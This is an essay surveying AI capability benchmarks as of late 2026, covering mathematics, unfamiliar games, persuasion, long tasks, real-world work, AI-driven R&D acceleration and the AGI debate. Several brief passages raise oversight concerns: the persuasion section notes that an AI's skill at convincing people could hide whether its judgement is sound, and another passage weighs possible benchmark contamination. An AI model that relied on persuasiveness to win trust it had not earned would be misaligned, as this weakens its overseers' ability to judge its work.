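### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and a later model solved 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave Astra's score as 98 per cent. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported the same month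 that Astra had since solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the tier can no longer distinguish between the best models.

The earlier and later scores come from slightly different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of the test, which fixed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4.

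OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions. If OpenAI had trained its models on those 28, the models should do better on them than on the other 20. Epoch AI found the opposite for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of the 28 and 55 per cent of the 20, though the difference could be due to chance.

The human comparison is with the people who wrote the problems, each of whom can solve at least one. But the problems come from many specialities, and few mathematicians could solve most of them, so Astra probably has a wider range than any single mathematician. The score doesn't show that Astra can solve problems whose answers nobody knows, or come up with new questions, as mathematicians do.

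Unsolved problems are a better test of that. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture says that if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, one can choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Astra made only a small but real gain on Epoch's set of open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*.

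Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, mentions a more ambitious claim in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*: somebody had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz hadn't yet examined it. Even if the steps are valid, people have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. In *AI #197* he describes an OpenAI paper in which an AI system may have built a new theory, whereas earlier systems had solved problems that people set. Critics say the paper should have cited existing work. If they're right, the theory is less original.

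### Unfamiliar games

Someone who has practised a test for years may do well at it without being good at anything else. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to prevent this by using small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, and then reach it.

Before the launch, the foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. People were able to solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this excludes players who gave up, the baseline is somewhat better than an average person's performance.

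ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score depended on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. With this second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

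Astra's score depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's harness with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

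People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems fair to let a machine do the same. It is reasonable to compare the higher score with human scores, but not with the scores of other models that used the standard harness. Many reports, including TNW's first, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models hadn't taken the same test.

Once machines learned to finish the games, they no longer needed more actions than people, though ARC Prize had expected that they would. This is good evidence that a model can learn something it wasn't taught. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI".

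In other areas, machines still do worse on unfamiliar problems. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Part of the higher score may therefore come from what Astra had read about old flaws.

### Persuasion and teamwork

Persuasion lacks the rules that settle who is right in games and mathematics, but researchers can measure it by what people do afterwards. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

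The comparison is strong because the humans were experts at the task and the donors gave up money they wanted to keep. But it doesn't show that the machines had better judgement about what was true or which cause deserved the money. If people assess a machine's answers by how convincing they are, its greater skill at persuasion may even make it harder to find out whether its judgement is also better than a human's.

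Language models seem much worse than humans at working together. Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026) describes a game in which players joined by a virtual rope must cross obstacles. Human teams won 84 per cent of their games and teams of AI models won 14 per cent. The models did worse as teams grew from two members to four. Only 25 of the more than 900 games had all-human teams, and Skillprint, which sells this kind of testing, published the result as a press release. A gap that size is unlikely to be luck, but part of it may come from the models' trouble moving a character around a screen.

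### Tasks that take people a week

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. They fitted a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of completing it is roughly

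p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a newer update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

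As METR (2026) explains, the horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than the person would, so a week-long horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for a week. The measurements are rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from under two hours to more than twenty.

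Models' time horizons get harder to measure as the models improve. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and by May 2026 METR had so few of these that it called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks, but it relies on estimates of how long they would take people. Timing someone on a month-long task takes a month, and a reliable figure needs many people and many tasks.

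Models can also produce better results than experts. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a test of 100 working scientific programs, which models had up to 12 hours to improve. On hidden tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the experts' solutions in 86 cases. But someone else had already chosen the problems, written the working programs and decided what counted as better.

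### How often does it work?

Completing half of all assignments would not be good enough for an employee, unless her work was easy to check. METR therefore also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which in its 2025 paper was about five times shorter than the 50 per cent one. The Decoder reported a larger drop for Claude Opus 4.5, from almost five hours to 27 minutes.

METR's curve gives a rough idea of how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. If the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, β is about 0.86, and the 99 per cent horizon is about 1/200 of the 50 per cent one. A model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would then complete eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, but would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The 99 per cent figure extends the curve well beyond what the data can support and may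 be very inaccurate, but it illustrates how a model could complete some week-long tasks and still be unreliable on much shorter ones.

OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, was tested on questions about real spreadsheets and reports. It answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its accuracy on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5 per cent, if it always failed on the remaining questions, and 91 per cent, if every question were equally hard, because 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625.

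Google DeepMind has built a test for the same weakness using simple questions. Most people who can answer such a question once can answer it again. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes how the test checks whether a model still answers correctly when someone repeats a question or rewords it slightly.

### Work without an answer key

In most jobs, nobody has an answer to compare the work with. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, tested AI on work of this kind in July 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

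Two papers are a small sample, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had their own solutions to the same problems. Newer models might also do better, but METR found a similar weakness in its November update, which included such models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

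Other tests with realistic work gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities. In GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the best model completed 12 per cent of long assignments in eleven fields. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. One assignment simulated the takeover of a snack company and gave the model about 2,000 files to search. A fair comparison would also require data on how many of these assignments a professional finishes in the same eight hours.

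OpenAI's researchers give some of their tasks to AI agents. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

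In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to criticise METR's chart, or at least what people infer from it. He calculates that the 80 per cent horizon on real research tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Forecasts based on benchmarks would put it at roughly six to nine hours.

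Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. The rest probably comes from the tasks, since a test that a computer can mark leaves out much of the messiness of real work. Researchers may also have given the agents harder jobs as the agents improved, which would hide some of the agents' progress. Naam has a good case that the charts exaggerate what AI does in an office. But his figures don't show that progress has stalled, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months.

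### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI research is an especially important skill for machines because Good's intelligence explosion depends on it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's account of its tests of the model, estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before.

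METR investigated from August to October, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the best estimate from Anthropic's own index was 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. On those figures, the rate of improvement without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

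Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's investigators had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if programmers write code 12 times as fast, their research may not speed up as much, because they may still have to wait for experiments.

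Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but says much of this was the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that growth in computing power doesn't explain it. Both could be right, because companies also spend money on people and data.

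OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth more than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI researchers who work on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind the two Astra models. Some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas jointly with an AI agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

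There is fairly good evidence that AI helps people do AI research faster, though nobody knows by how much. This evidence doesn't show that machines do the research better than people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still use AI mainly as an assistant.

### Has human-level AI arrived?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who have both worked at Google, argued in a 2023 essay that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was already here, meaning that language models could do many kinds of task, including some that nobody had trained them for. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that had many faults but was the first general-purpose electronic computer. In September 2026, after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the Spanish newspaper Expansión ran an article headlined "AGI has arrived". It also reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of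 the AI companies, disputed this.

Much of the disagreement is about what "artificial general intelligence" means. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require breadth, which today's models clearly have. Genewein and colleagues require the ability of the median person, and a model that beats the public at unfamiliar games and debaters at debating has arguably reached that level. ARC Prize requires a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no model has shown that it can do this.

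LeCun said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, which is an objection to the technology rather than a dispute about words. He could be right even if they keep breaking records, because the remaining abilities may need a different kind of system. But his claim becomes harder to believe each time a language model acquires an ability that critics thought it would lack.

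Forecasts also depend on what forecasters think they are predicting. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition that required the machine to be better than 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a machine exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of superforecasters.

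In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, expected much earlier dates: August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. "Weakly general" AI means a single system that can pass tests including a conversation, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The tests for general AI include a longer conversation and assembling a model car, which requires a robot.

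The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is probably true of progress on benchmarks. But if Naam is right about offices, a forecaster who corrects only for benchmarks will expect machines to replace professionals sooner than they will.

### Which denials have failed?

Machines can now do some things that people claimed they never could. They find things their makers didn't know, in mathematics as well as in the closed world of board games. They can learn the rules and purpose of an unfamiliar game without instructions. A machine that persuades people better than experts do has to cope with whatever they say back, although Landgrebe and Smith thought human behaviour too changeable for any trained model to cope with. A single model now outperforms most people in several unrelated subjects, so the trade-off that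 Kelly illustrated with the Swiss army knife hasn't kept general systems below the level of ordinary people, or even of many specialists.

Kelly's forecast that no single entity will do everything better than we do has held so far. A job is usually a series of tasks, and failing at one can spoil the whole job. If an assignment has 20 steps and a machine gets each right 95 per cent of the time, it will complete the assignment without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. A person who is slower and less able at most of the steps may finish more assignments because she notices her mistakes and goes back to fix them.

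The tests also cover a biased selection of tasks. Tasks whose answers a computer can mark are the easiest to train a model on and the easiest to test it on. The published victories therefore come mostly from the kind of work machines should be best at. More victories of the same kind would be little evidence of how well machines can choose a research question, run a household or decide what a client really needs.
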